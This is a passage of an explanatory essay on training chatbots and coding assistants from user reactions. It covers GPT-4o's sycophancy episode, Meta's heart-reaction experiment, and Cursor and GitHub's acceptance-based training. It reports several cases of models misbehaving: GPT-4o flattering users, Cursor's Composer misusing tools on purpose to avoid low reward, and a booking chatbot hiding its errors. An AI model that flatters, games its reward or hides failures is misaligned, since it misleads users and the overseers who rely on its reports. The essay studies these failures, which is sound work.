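| Total, with 20% of the weight on thumbs | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Total, with 30% of the weight on thumbs | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The main reward is still higher for the honest answer, but the flattering answer gets the higher combined reward once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have more than a quarter of the weight. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer the training encourages.

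The update looked good in OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used ChatGPT. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy.

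OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. The test on users was a poor check on this update because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will do well on a test that counts them.

According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, a version called "HH" did best in OpenAI's tests because people came back to it more often. The team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's own account mentions doubts among its testers, but not such a direct warning.

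The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

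OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people eventually tire of flattery. But as with recommenders, training for long-term satisfaction can also strengthen a system's incentive to change what satisfies people.

In its second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if users reacted well. It also planned to give its expert testers' impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try updates early. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts thought small fixes might help, but that fully solving the problem would require more substantial changes to how companies train their models.

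The episode is the clearest real example of a chatbot going wrong after training on its users' reactions, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. Hired labellers also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so removing the ratings might have reduced the flattery without ending it.

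### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that comes closer to isolating the effect of one signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, called a Love reaction, but they do this for only about one message in a thousand.

Han and colleagues say their approach draws on recommenders' long history of learning from behaviour, and they cite YouTube's 2016 paper, so the influence of recommenders on chatbot training is documented in this case. They call hearts implicit feedback, although users press them deliberately.

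They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of messages with a heart on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation. People who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give it hearts and to come back.

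The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a user would give a heart. Its average score predicted changes in the number of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and tested each on a million prompts from users.

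| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The paper's introduction says that training kept the chatbot helpful and safe while raising hearts by up to 28%, but the version that gained 28% lost 16% of its helpfulness score. The milder version's gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%.

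People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a version trained with less weight on hearts said goodbye to a user who had just greeted it. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes repeated its farewells while the user typed gibberish.

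The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. If an extra "bye" doubles a message's chance of a heart, adding one to another 2.1% of messages would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rise probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone and more frequent exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may welcome cheerfulness but a wrong answer could do harm.

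Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations, the opposite of what one might expect from a system trained to maximise engagement. By contrast, one of Jaques and colleagues' chatbots had learned to ask a question every turn. Training on users' reactions doesn't always make a chatbot more addictive, because the side effects depend on when and why people give the reaction.

Training on hearts also discouraged appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just declined a request. Han and colleagues tried removing such cases from the training data, but this hardly helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

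### Code that programmers keep

Programming assistants have a better source of feedback, because a programmer can run the code and will usually delete it if it's wrong. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept.

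Suppose the company wants the model to make a suggestion only if the chance that the programmer will accept it, p, is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. The expected reward for making a suggestion is then

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only if p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, for example because it accounts for the size of each suggestion.

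The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), but programmers had fewer bad ones to ignore. A feed that maximised clicks would have no such reason to show people less, because a video that nobody clicks on only takes up a place on the screen.

Acceptance can still be a misleading measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company designed the first version of Copilot, its programming assistant, to maximise the acceptance rate. GitHub came to think that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and it now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the programmer's code. YouTube made a similar move from clicks to watch time, but code that someone keeps is better evidence of value than a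 video that someone doesn't turn off. GitHub reports that a newer model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

A measure based on characters could reward suggestions simply for being long. An early version of GitHub's training did produce suggestions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments, although GitHub doesn't attribute this to a particular measure. GitHub added a penalty for excessive comments.

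Cursor has also applied its method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours, each trained on reactions to the last. In a test on users, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. The model was also 10% faster, which may account for some of the improvement.

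Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so those examples couldn't lower its reward. The model learned to misuse tools on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask the programmer questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers began counting incorrect tool use as a failure and changed the reward for edits.

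### The case for users' reactions

Han and colleagues argue that hired labellers follow rules written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want. A chatbot exists to help its users, so training it to please labellers also optimises a proxy. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can reproduce the computer on which a programming assistant works much better than they can simulate the person giving it instructions.

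There are good reasons to collect reactions from users. A labeller who judges code for a stranger's project may not know what the stranger was trying to do, and won't be there if the code fails a week later. Users also bring problems that no researcher thought to include in a set of test questions.

Jackson and colleagues also think that real users make cheating easier to catch, because people trying to get something done will object if the model fails. Cursor did catch both of Composer's tricks. But users can object only to failures they notice. A programmer soon finds out if her code doesn't run, but the simulated travellers in the booking task didn't know they had no ticket. A person who gets flattering advice about leaving a job may not learn for months that it was bad.

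Signs of dissatisfaction may be safer to train on than signs of delight. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Chai, predicting retries improved retention more than predicting longer conversations, and avoiding the lowest ratings improved it more than pursuing the highest. But training on negative reactions can also produce bad behavior. The chatbot in the booking task learned to hide errors because admitting them brought bad ratings.

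### What companies say they optimise for

Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other companies with language models either trained them on fixed datasets or hired labellers, and released a new model only every few months. Cursor's five-hour cycle is closer to how a video app learns from its users. Companies can also use reactions without training on them directly. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts to decide whether to release a new model, provided the company also checks for qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

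Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they don't want their chatbots to repeat the faults of engagement-driven apps. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

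As with feeds, people may also return out of habit or loneliness. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. According to The Decoder's account of the Times's reporting, daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. If that account is right, the version that OpenAI's staff considered too sycophantic did best on the measure that OpenAI later presented as a sign of usefulness.
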